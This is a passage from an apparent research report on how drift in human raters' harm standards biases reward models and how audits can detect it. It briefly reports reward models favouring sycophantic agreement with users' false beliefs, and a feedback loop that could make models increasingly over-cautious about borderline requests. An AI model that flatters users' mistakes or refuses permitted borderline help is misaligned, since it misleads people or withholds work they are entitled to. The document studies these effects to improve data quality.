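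Something similar has happened with judgments of quality. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from two unnamed models. The analysis includes only models whose versions had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The same voters also chose it more often over time. In 2024, however, when voters chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start.

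Chen and colleagues suggest that voters may have raised the quality they required, or examined answers more closely and noticed more flaws. Noticing real flaws is an improvement under almost any aim. A higher requirement is useful to a company that wants to know whether today's users are satisfied, but misleading to one that wants to know whether its model has become worse. Chen and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, and they advise platforms to report one measure based on a fixed standard and another based on the current standard. The voters were volunteers judging quality, so harm raters may not have changed in the same way.

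### Concept creep

Ideas of harm also change in society at large. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the widening of psychology's harm-related concepts over decades. Concepts such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice have come to include new kinds of behavior and milder cases. "Bullying", for example, once referred mostly to children at school and now also covers adults at work. Haslam attributes the trend mainly to growing sensitivity to harm.

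Researchers disagree about whether this is progress. Haslam considers many of the changes well motivated, but worries that wide concepts can turn ordinary experience into pathology and encourage people to see themselves as powerless victims. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt was more sharply critical in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (2016), where he connected concept creep with censorship at universities, the subject of a newspaper article he had written with Haslam. Defenders reply that a wider concept can give people a name for injuries that others used to dismiss, such as emotional abuse. The psychologist Mina Cikara, in a published response to Haslam, described expanding concepts as a source of empowerment. McBain (2022) reports in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war* that Haslam had not expected his paper to draw him into such a public dispute.

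Concept creep differs from a rater's drift during a session. It happens across a population, and new raters show its effects from their first day. It also widens concepts, whereas a rater's boundary for harm can move either way and may move back when the queue changes.

Society's concept of harm also changes much more slowly than raters' judgments can. If society's boundary for harm fell by a full standard deviation in 30 years, it would fall by less than 0.02 standard deviations during a six-month project. In the experiment by Eckman and colleagues, the order of the tweets alone made a difference of roughly 0.47. A client who sees a large shift within a few weeks should therefore not attribute it to changing social values.

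People's standards can change faster when what they judge changes fast. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues found 14 pairs of models with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare. The share of "both are bad" votes for these pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in about five months, a shift of roughly 0.29 standard deviations on the same scale. People who joined the site later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so they probably brought higher expectations. In such a case, replacing long-serving raters with new ones would not restore the old standard.

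### Telling refinement from drift

A client who notices a shift can ask whether the rater can give a reason for it, would relabel earlier items, and still holds the view after a break, though no single answer is enough to show that the shift is an improvement.

A useful reason identifies a feature of the response, such as "It names two products that react and gives no warning." That could go into a guideline, unlike "this kind of thing seems worse to me now." But people are good at producing reasons, and Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators gave them even for labels that proved unstable. The client can make the test stricter by giving the written reason to a second rater who hasn't seen the queue. If the second rater assigns the same new labels, the reason accounts for the change.

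Someone who has refined their concept should also want to correct their earlier labels, as several of Shankar and colleagues' participants did. But a rater whose boundary has dropped in a queue of mild items will also judge old items more strictly if they see them in that queue. The labels each rater changes help distinguish the two cases. A rater who has learned about toxic gas should relabel items about cleaning products but not rude jokes, while a rater with a lower boundary will probably relabel borderline items of every kind. Kulesza and colleagues found that people revised more labels, and labeled more consistently, when a tool kept their earlier decisions in view.

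After a break, tiredness should have passed and the influence of recent items weakened, but a considered view should remain. The client would need more than one item to test this. Zhang and colleagues calculate from the inconsistency in their data that one researcher's score for one idea would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that the researcher's view had changed. Averaging over nine ideas would reduce this to about 1.5 points, if the random errors were independent.

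A view can also last for bad reasons. Feedback had a lasting influence in Wolfe's skin lesion experiment, so a break may not undo the effect of a badly chosen set of gold questions. The table lists the predicted effects of each cause of a shift toward "harmful". These predictions are based on evidence from other tasks and still need testing with harm raters.

| Cause of the shift | Reason that a second rater can apply | Earlier labels the rater would change | After a break with a normal mix of items |
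|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Yes | Those the reason covers | The view remains |
| A run of mild items | Probably not | Borderline items of all kinds | The view probably fades |
| Tiredness | No | No clear pattern | The view fades |
| Feedback from gold questions with too many harmful items | Probably not | Borderline items of all kinds | The view may remain |

A rater can pass all three tests and still disagree with the client. They might decide that any advice about fasting is harmful because some readers have eating disorders, relabel their earlier items to match, and hold the same view a month later. In a descriptive project, the client should record that opinion with its date. In a prescriptive project, the client has to either adopt the rater's rule for everyone or ask the rater to keep applying the old one.

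## What does drift do to a reward model?

If nobody notices that raters' standards have shifted, the developer trains one reward model on labels from before and after the shift. The effect depends mainly on the type of label and on whether the raters moved in the same direction. The evidence consists of algebra and experiments with artificial errors and biases, and none of it measures what real drift among harm raters has done to a reward model.

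### From choices to scores

For preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula connects a reward model's scores to raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula also works in reverse, from votes to scores:

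score gap = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

Neither version includes the rater or the date. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard training therefore treats a change in preferences as noise in the labels. If 90% of raters prefer A in March and 30% prefer it in June, with equally many labels from each month, the reward model fits 60%, which is wrong for both months.

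### Why the type of label matters

A shift in a rater's boundary directly changes their binary harm labels. In the earlier example, a rater whose boundary fell from 0.75 to 0.25 switched about 17% of a batch from harmless to harmful. A classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new labels would give items between the two boundaries roughly a 50% chance of being harmful. It could still rank items correctly, because the worst ones are labeled harmful in both periods. But a developer who blocks everything above a fixed score, such as 40%, would start to block these borderline items.

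Binary labels carry another risk if the responses also changed over time. If raters became stricter in the same month that a new model's responses entered the queue, the classifier could learn to associate the new model's style, such as longer answers, with harm. Preference pairs give some protection when both responses come from the same model, because they share its style.

When raters only judge which of two responses is more harmful, a shift in their threshold for harm doesn't change their answers, because they compare the two severities directly.

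An overall preference is more vulnerable to drift because the rater weighs harm against helpfulness. For example, a rater might subtract 2 points from a response's helpfulness for every point of severity above their boundary.

| Response | Helpfulness | Severity | Overall value, boundary at 3 | Overall value, boundary at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The rater prefers A by 6 to 5 when the boundary is at 3, but prefers B by 5 to 2 when it is at 1. The preference flips when the boundary drops below 2.5, even though the rater still considers A more helpful and more harmful than B by the same amounts as before.

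Many pairs would keep their labels because the gap between the two responses' scores would stay the same. When the boundary fell to 1, two responses with a severity of 3 or more would each lose 4 extra points, and two with a severity of 1 or less would lose nothing. The shift mostly affects pairs in which one response is riskier and more helpful than the other, which are also the pairs from which a model learns when to refuse.

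If the overall values are on the same scale as reward scores, the Bradley-Terry formula shows what a reward model would learn from a mix of old and new labels for this pair.

| Share of labels given after the shift | Votes for A | Score gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.68 |
| 34% | 50% | About 0 |
| 50% | 39% | −0.45 |
| 100% | 5% | −3.00 |

Once slightly more than a third of the labels come from after the shift, the reward model scores B above A. When half do, it learns a mild preference for B, which matches neither the raters' earlier preference for A nor their later, much stronger preference for B.

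Graded preferences, such as NVIDIA's, add another boundary that can move. A rater might begin to write "significantly better" where they used to write "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how developers have used such grades. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a larger score gap for stronger grades. For HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, researchers gave the strongest grade three times the weight of the weakest. Under that scheme, this change in grading could triple a pair's influence even though the rater still preferred the same response.

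Afsharrad and colleagues instead have the reward model learn from the data how large a gap each grade represents. Their models predicted held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time. This avoids choosing the weights by hand, but the model learns a single set of cutoffs for the whole dataset. If raters' use of the grades changed halfway through, the cutoffs would be a compromise between the earlier use and the later one.

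### How a small shift can grow

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace a shift from the labels to the finished language model. They focus on rater state, meaning a rater's current mood, attention and strain. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, which is well documented among content moderators, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

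This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and the paper contains no measurements of raters. Its algebra still applies to anything that changes preferences, including a shift in what raters count as harmful.

Suppose raters normally prefer response A with probability p. In a share f of the labels, their state or standard has shifted and changes that probability by d. The average is then

average preference for A = p + f × d

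If 20% of labels come from raters whose concept of harm has shifted, and the shift makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the average chance of choosing A rises by 3 points, for example from 0.50 to 0.53. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of 0.53 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.50.

The reward model converts this average into a score gap. An average of 0.50 gives a gap of 0, and an average of 0.53 gives a gap of ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or about 0.12. The same 3-point shift widens the gap more when raters already lean one way. Going from 0.80 to 0.83 widens it by about 0.20.

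Next, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from its original behavior. In the ideal case, a change in the score gap multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by

exp(change in score gap ÷ penalty)

The table applies this to a gap of 0.12 and a model that at first produced A and B equally often.

| Penalty | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share of the two responses |
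|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

Son and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 in their experiments with language models. With that penalty, a 3-point shift in the labels could become a 27-point shift in what the model writes. The effect may be smaller in practice, because training rarely reaches the ideal solution and responses A and B compete with many others.

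An experiment on a different bias supports the last step. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied reward models that favor agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

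They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and reduced it on the others. If drifted labels led the reward model to score cautious responses slightly higher, the same selection would make a model's output more cautious.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the change is larger when the model already gives both kinds of response fairly often. A model that always refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent has little room to become more cautious about it, while one that answers half of all questions about fasting has much more. Drift in borderline labels could therefore affect responses to borderline prompts the most.

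### Why more raters may not help

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also explain why a shift can be hard to measure when raters share working conditions. Raters at one contractor may see similar items, follow the same local rulings and work the same hours, so their labels can be correlated. A standard formula from survey research gives the number of independent raters that would provide equally precise information:

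effective number = number of raters ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between labels within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and the effective number is about 48.

If each rater gives one label, the margin of error for a 50% share is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and 14 points with 48. With 48, a 3-point shift would be easy to miss. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so the figure of 48 only illustrates how much a modest correlation could matter.

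The correlation makes the shift harder to see but doesn't make it larger. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, the average moves by 3 points whether the correlation is 0 or 0.2. Raters who never meet can still produce a biased average if the same conditions push them all in the same direction.

### Which drift averages out?

When raters see items in different random orders, the influence of the previous item acts like random error, which narrows score gaps without reversing them. In the earlier example with the boundary at 3, reversing 10% of labels at random would lower A's share of the votes from 73% to 68%, and A would still win.

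When raters drift independently, their drifts also partly cancel out. Suppose half the raters move their boundary from 3 to 4 and the other half from 3 to 2. A then gets 95% of the votes from the lenient half and 27% from the strict half, or 61% overall. The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap falls from 1 to 0.45.

Drift that raters share does not cancel out. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this in *BA-DPO* by adding signatures to pairs of responses and simulating 60 annotators who, on average, favored women's names and names common among Black Americans. They then trained language models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

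Before training, the models used each kind of name about equally often. Afterwards, they used women's names about 96% of the time and names associated with Black Americans about 99% of the time. The shift on race was nearly total even though a third of the annotators had leaned the other way. By analogy, a few raters who keep their old standard may not protect a reward model when most raters drift.

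Ferrara and colleagues also explain mathematically why the shared part of a bias is the dangerous part. A language model never learns which annotator judged which pair, so it can reproduce only what the annotators have in common. The votes show how annotators differ, but not whether their common level is right. If a whole team dislikes responses with dosage advice, no one can tell from the votes alone whether the advice is dangerous or the team is too strict.

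Extra checks have the same limitation if the checkers share the bias. In *JABER* (2026), a method for checking preference labels, several judges may support a label because it is correct or because they all favor something irrelevant, such as the longer response.

As models become safer, every rater sees fewer harmful responses, which is likely to make their standards drift in the same direction. In the laboratory, people without feedback tended to become stricter as examples of a category became rare. If harm raters do the same, the reward model will penalize borderline responses more, and the next language model trained with it will be more cautious. Its responses will contain even less harm, which could make raters stricter again.

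With feedback, the loop could work in the opposite direction. Raters would become more lenient as harm became rare, and the next model would give riskier responses, more of them harmful. That increase would tend to make raters stricter again. No experiment has tested either loop. Developers can interrupt both by revising the guideline or by adding attack prompts that keep harmful responses in the queue.

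### Experiments with wrong labels

Random labeling errors do fairly little harm to a reward model's accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, trained two kinds of reward model on the result, and tested them on pairs with their original labels. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

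The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive to wrong labels. For the smaller model, it fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when 33% were. A reward model can therefore keep ranking most pairs correctly while scoring the two responses closer together.

More data can make up for random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used simulated noise to change 33.6% of 300,000 labels and still found the scaling trend its theory predicts, though the fit was slightly looser than without noise. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

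Label errors damage a reward model more when they occur on close pairs. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in three ways and counted how many test pairs the smaller model then ranked differently.

| Labels reversed | Test pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| A random 30% | 20% |
| The 30% with the clearest preferences | 23% |
| The 30% with the closest preferences | 40% |

Reversing half of all labels at random, which removes any useful information, changed the order of 44% of test pairs. Reversing the labels on only the closest 30% of pairs did almost as much damage.

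Real labeling errors may also fall mostly on difficult cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%, and notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Similarly, when raters shift where they draw the line on harm, the change mainly affects close decisions.

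Wu's experiment doesn't simulate drift, because Wu reversed close pairs in both directions, whereas a stricter rater would change only those in which the riskier response had won. That rater would change fewer labels, but every change would push the reward model toward caution. The bias that Ferrara and colleagues planted is closer to this one-sided change, although a language model can learn a preference for certain names much more easily than a standard of harm.

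The original labels in Wu's dataset already contained many errors. When 50 people judged a selection of the test pairs, they agreed with the recorded labels only 56% of the time. Because the experiment added errors to these flawed labels, it may understate how much better a reward model trained on reliable labels would be.

Standard tests can miss the damage. In another experiment, Wu used reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. When half of the training labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen responses no higher than random ones. Yet the damaged model's own scores for its choices rose steadily as it had more responses to choose from.

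Shared drift is even harder to notice. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those comparisons come from the same raters, they contain the same bias. A reward model that has learned the raters' drifted standard will then score well on the test.

### Training on preferences that change

Some training methods take the date of each label into account. Son and colleagues let the reward for a response vary over time and give older labels less weight:

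weight of a label = γ^age

Each label's weight is γ raised to the power of the label's age, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and age is the number of time steps between the label and the newest ones. γ is often set to 0.95, so a label 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new one, and a label 50 steps old counts 8% as much. With γ at 1, all labels count equally, as in ordinary training.

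They tested the method on preferences that changed at a known time. In one test, they spread prompts and responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data over 100 time steps. An existing reward model chose the more helpful response in the early pairs and the safer one in the late pairs. They then checked whether a language model trained on the whole set had learned the late preferences.

Discounting old labels improved accuracy over ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points after a large, recent change in preferences, and by more than 10 points in a test where preferences changed gradually. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

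The simulated changes were much larger than any shift researchers have found in harm labels. In the most favorable tests, the preferred response changed in up to 90% or even all of the pairs. Son and colleagues report that the methods performed similarly when it changed in 70% of pairs or fewer. Discounting may therefore help little if drift reverses only the closest pairs.

Discounting older labels also assumes that the newest preferences are the right ones. This makes sense if raters have learned about a new danger, or if the developer wants to follow current opinion. But if raters have become tired, or stricter only because harm has become rare, the method gives the most weight to the worst labels. The developer would do better to favor the period when raters followed the guideline most closely.

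Research from 2026 deals more with models that continue to learn. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes training that fits current preferences while penalizing departures from behavior developers have already validated. The penalty would limit the damage from drifted labels, but it would also make the model slower to learn from real improvements in raters' judgment. Developers would still have to decide whether a change in the labels was drift or improvement.

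Other new methods avoid that conflict or apply to a single user. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a model on 1,500 interactions and introduced a new user preference after every 500. The model learned all three preferences without losing the earlier ones, but they were compatible, as when a user wants answers that are both concise and casual. A strict and a lenient harm standard conflict because a borderline response can't be both acceptable and unacceptable.

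*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that keep a record of a user's preferences and revise outdated entries, such as a favorite drink. Users are free to change their preferences, but hired raters are supposed to apply the client's definition of harm, so a system that updated after every change in their labels could learn their mistakes as new policy.

It may be better to estimate the shift and remove it. Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, gives each annotator a separate bias term during training. In tests with planted biases, it removed 81% to 95% of their effect. With 227 real annotators who favored longer answers, it removed about half of the extra length that ordinary DPO produced. The developer has to specify the bias in advance and be able to detect it in the text, which is easy for length but hard for borderline harm.

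A developer could adapt this method to drift by giving a bias term to each month instead of each annotator, although Ferrara and colleagues did not test this. Their proof requires annotators to be linked by shared comparisons, either directly or through other annotators. Months would need the same kind of overlap. Without it, the developer couldn't tell whether raters had become stricter between March and June or the responses had become riskier. With enough overlap, the developer could estimate the difference between the two months' standards, but would still need outside evidence to decide which standard to keep.

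## How can an audit of preference data find drift?

An audit searches a labeling project's records for signs that raters' standards have drifted, and it has to rule out other causes of changes in the labels. Most public preference datasets lack the records needed to do this.

### What an audit needs

| Record | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Rater identity (a code is enough) | Compare each rater with their own earlier labels |
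| Timestamps | Place labels before or after an event, and work out the length of sessions and breaks |
| Item order | Measure the influence of the items just before |
| Guideline version | Separate a new rule from a new habit |
| Repeated items | See whether the same person's label for the same item has changed |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that preference datasets often include timestamps but identify raters less reliably. The datasets usually lack records of what raters saw earlier, how long they worked and which other tasks they did.

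*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which deals mostly with AI judges, proposes labeling every score with the policy version in force at the time. Scores from human raters need this label just as much, and it would have to cover informal rulings too.

The next table shows what six public datasets supply.

| Dataset | Rater | Time | Order | Guideline version | Same person, same item again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
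| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | No | No | No | No | Impossible to tell |
| OpenAI's summarization comparisons | Code | Batch number | No | No | Not marked |
| Chatbot Arena 33K | Code | Yes | From the timestamps | No guideline | Only by chance |
| Arena 140K | Session | Yes | Place within a conversation | No guideline | Almost never |
| PRISM | Code | End of each conversation | Turn | No guideline | A few, by chance |
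| PluriHarms | Code | One session | Random for each person | One set of instructions | No |

Anthropic's comparisons deal directly with harm, but outsiders can't use them to track individual raters. Baselight, which hosts a copy, lists only two columns, for the chosen and rejected responses. OpenAI's summarization data is more detailed. A sample record includes a worker code, a batch number and the worker's confidence.

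LMSYS (2023), the group that started Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with coded user IDs and timestamps. Arena (2025) describes a larger release, covering April to July 2025, that also records each vote's place within a continuous conversation. But the site's volunteers write their own prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that these prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. The data therefore contain no anchor items, which are items that raters see again at planned times without feedback.

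### What drift looks like when records are missing

If labels have no dates, an audit can mistake drift for a demographic difference. Suppose every rater flags 30% of items in March and 40% in June, and the project collects equally many labels in both months. Younger raters give 20% of the March labels and 80% of the June labels. In the pooled data, younger raters flag 38% of items and older raters 32%. An analyst would conclude that younger people are stricter about harm, although the two groups had the same standard in each month.

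Drift can also make good raters look bad, because many clients judge raters by how often they agree with the majority. If eight of ten raters gradually start to flag jokes about drunk driving, the two who keep to the guideline will disagree with the majority on every such joke. The client may then dismiss the only people who haven't drifted. Attention checks offer limited protection. In Mou and colleagues' data, half of the 18 photograph labelers whose accuracy fell sharply had passed theirs.

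Changes in raters and changes in the model are especially easy to confuse. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. One reviewer worked alone until May 21, when a second joined and took about half of each batch. The second reviewer was stricter, with scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches.

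The average score stayed almost flat from March to August, but after adjusting for who had scored each recording, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.53 standard deviations. A change of staff had hidden the agent's improvement. If the agent had stayed the same, the stricter reviewer would have made it look worse. Zhang and Esposito could separate the agent's improvement from the change in reviewers only because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches.

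### Comparing anchor items early and late

The most direct way to test for drift is to give raters the same items near the start of a project and again near the end. The analyst counts how many labels changed from harmless to harmful and how many changed the other way. Since random inconsistency largely cancels out, a clear majority in one direction is evidence of drift.

A single rater seldom provides enough evidence. For a rater who flags 40% of 50 anchors, the standard error of the before-after difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

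standard error = √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. If this rater's share rose from 40% to 50%, the analyst couldn't distinguish the rise from chance.

The formula treats the two rounds as unrelated, which overstates the standard error because people repeat many of their labels. If a rater changes only 10 of the 50 labels, the standard error is √10 ÷ 50, or 6.3 points, so a 10-point shift could still be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift in one rater, an audit would need about 160 anchors if the rater changed a fifth of their labels, and about 380 if the rounds were unrelated.

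Pooling raters helps a great deal, at least in theory. The table keeps the more cautious figure of 9.8 points for each rater.

| Raters and assumptions | Standard error of the average shift |
|---|---|
| One rater | 9.8 points |
| 40 independent raters who all shift by the same amount | 1.55 points |
| 40 independent raters whose true shifts vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points | 2.2 points |
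| The same 40 raters, with a correlation of 0.1 between their measured changes | 4.9 points |

Under the simplest assumptions, an audit with 40 raters would detect a 10-point shift easily and a 4-point shift fairly well. With the small correlation in the last row, a 10-point shift is barely twice the standard error. Hiring more raters would then hardly help, because the standard error could never fall below about 4.4 points.

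Such a correlation could arise if a news story about a poisoning made one anchor look worse to everybody, or if the whole team had a rushed week. Using anchors on more topics and repeating them in several weeks would reduce the influence of any one story or week.

A clear shift in one direction on the anchor items, which raters label more than once, shows that the labels for those items have changed, but not why. Learning, tiredness, a run of mild items or a new guideline could each have that effect. Finding no shift doesn't rule out drift. Raters may remember their first labels, or they may have become stricter about medicines and more lenient about jokes, so that the changes cancel out. And if every anchor is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, the raters' boundary for harm can move a long way without changing any of the anchors' labels.

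### Relating labels to severity and position

Anchors make up a small part of the data. To use the rest, an analyst can fit a regression, a formula that predicts each label from properties of the item and its place in the rater's work:

log odds of "harmful" = a + b × severity + c × position + d × severity × position

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of "harmful" divided by the chance of "harmless". Position runs from 0 at the start of the work to 1 at the end. Each rater has their own intercept, a, for how strict they are at the start, and slope, c, for how much stricter they become.

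The last term distinguishes a moving boundary from a loss of sensitivity. For example, let severity run from −2 to 2, with a = 0 and b = 2. The boundary moves if c = 0.5 and d = 0, while sensitivity falls if c = 0 and d = −1.

| Item | Chance of "harmful" at the start | At the end, if the boundary has dropped | At the end, if sensitivity has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (−2) | 2% | 3% | 12% |
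| Borderline (0) | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Severe (2) | 98% | 99% | 88% |

If raters lower their boundary for harm, their labels change mainly on borderline items. Raters who become less able to tell harmful items from harmless ones still label borderline items harmful 50% of the time, but they make errors on clearly harmful and clearly harmless items. Adding only borderline anchors would therefore not reveal this loss of sensitivity.

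The severity scores must come from people outside the project. If the analyst used the raters' own average, any drift the raters shared would also shift the severity scores, and the slope would not show it. The outside panel should see the items in random order and be large enough to give reliable scores. Broukhim and colleagues recommend three or four raters per item for moderate reliability.

Educational testing, where examiners differ in strictness, commonly uses formulas with an intercept for each rater. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied one to 6,312 ratings by 15 people who had scored summaries for OpenAI. In the raw averages, the T5 model ranked above the models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. After adjustment for differences between raters, two of those OpenAI models ranked highest, above the summaries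 written by people.

Like Ferrara and colleagues' method, this adjustment works only if shared items link the raters. It also has no term for time, so it assumes that each rater's strictness stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes common rater models for making this assumption, since raters may change during an assessment and earlier items may influence later scores. The slope c relaxes this assumption.

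Anyone comparing published severity figures should also check whether a high score means that a rater labels more items harmful or fewer. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies such a model to hate speech, raters with high "severity" label fewer comments hateful because their threshold is higher.

One intercept and slope per rater may be too few. Zhang and Esposito's stricter reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher about the agent's delays but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures than the other reviewer. The two differed most on judgments of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing. By analogy, a harm audit should estimate each rater's slope separately for weapons, medical advice and insults, as far as the number of labels allows.

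Preference pairs need a different formula, because a position term on its own would show only whether raters increasingly choose the response on the left. What matters is how much weight they give to harm:

log odds of preferring A = h × (helpfulness of A − helpfulness of B) − (s + m × position) × (severity of A − severity of B)

If m is positive, raters give more weight to harm as they go on. With h and s at 1 and m at 0.5, a response that scores one point higher than the other on both helpfulness and severity wins 50% of the time at the start and 38% at the end.

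Neither formula identifies a cause by itself. A formula needs a term for the rater's place in the session to capture fatigue that builds over a day and fades overnight, and a term for the date to capture gradual change over months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest measuring the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent items. If the slope disappears once the formula includes this share, the mix of items probably explains the shift better than the passage of time.

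### Looking for breaks

A slow change in standards shifts the labels gradually, whereas a new guideline or model usually shifts them suddenly. To check for a sudden shift, the analyst compares labels from the same raters shortly before and after the guideline or model changed. If the project also has anchors, using them alongside this comparison narrows down the possible explanations.

| Anchors | New items | Most likely explanation |
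|---|---|---|
| No change | Raters suddenly flag more | The items have changed, for example because of a new model |
| Sudden change on the topics in the new guideline | Sudden change on the same topics | Raters are applying the new rule |
| Sudden change on all topics | Sudden change on all topics | A new form, or a broader reading of the guideline |
| Gradual change | Gradual change | Drift |

These patterns are only a guide, because raters who need two weeks to absorb a new rule will produce a gradual change, and a sudden change in the mix of items can shift a boundary within a day.

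The list of dates should include changes to the form. Arena introduced a new interface on May 27, 2025, in the middle of the period its data cover. Its published statistics for the new interface also include only the first vote in each continuous conversation. Someone who compared votes from April and July without accounting for these changes could mistake a change in layout or counting for a change in what voters want.

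Analysts who search every date for a jump in scores will eventually find one by chance, so they should choose the dates beforehand. They can also test dates on which nothing relevant changed. Zhang and Esposito had three such dates, when an outside supplier launched new models that the interviewing agent didn't use. If scores jump as much on these dates as on the dates of relevant changes, the jumps are weak evidence of drift.

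### Checking whether raters move together

For each rater and week, the analyst can calculate how far the labels depart from what the regression would predict if nothing changed over time. If one rater becomes stricter while the others hold steady, the cause is probably personal. If all the raters at one contractor shift in the same week and those at another don't, the cause is more likely to be a local ruling or a different queue.

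Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect labels to change across raters around the time guidelines are revised or sensitive material suddenly increases. If strain from an earlier moderation job causes the changes, raters' previous assignments should predict their labels. If distressing prompts in the preference work cause them, labels should shift within a session as those prompts become more frequent. The hypothesis loses support if labels stay stable after the analyst controls for topic, model version and guideline.

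Agreement between raters can't rule out shared drift. Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers overlapped in nine batches, and the gap between them varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations without a trend, so the reviewers didn't drift steadily apart. But if both had become more lenient at the same rate, the gap would have looked the same and the agent would have seemed to improve. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they can't tell from the scores whether the agent improved or both reviewers became more lenient.

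They looked for outside evidence and found that support tickets about interviews had fallen by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This makes a real improvement more likely, though the mix of applicants also changed. A more direct check would have been to have the reviewers rescore some March recordings in August, because the recordings themselves would not have changed.

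### Audits so far

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the phrase "rather than" has spread in research papers, comes closest to a complete drift audit. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. Annoyance, like harm, has no agreed boundary. Only about one recent use in ten annoyed either annotator. The team hid 80 repeated items in the later work and tested whether labels changed with position.

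| Check | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats that got the same label | 76% | 84% |
| Repeats that changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Repeats that changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| Share labeled "annoying" in each fifth of the work | 6%, 11%, 10%, 12%, 8% | 5%, 6%, 8%, 6%, 9% |
| Change in the odds of "annoying" from start to end | × 0.9 (p = 0.88) | × 2.5 (p = 0.07) |

The first annotator felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase, but the labels show no overall trend, which is a good reason not to rely on raters' own reports of drift. The second annotator's labels lean toward "annoying", though not quite significantly.

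The repeats could easily have missed a real change. With only seven labels moving into or out of "annoying", the standard error for the first annotator is about 3.3 points, so a rise from 10% to 15% would not have been clearly distinguishable from chance variation.

The annotators labeled the two batches on different days. For papers from 2026, the second annotator's rate of marking uses as annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Levari and colleagues found that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. The second batch had a larger share of recent papers, where annoying uses are more common, so this effect would lead us to expect the rate to fall.

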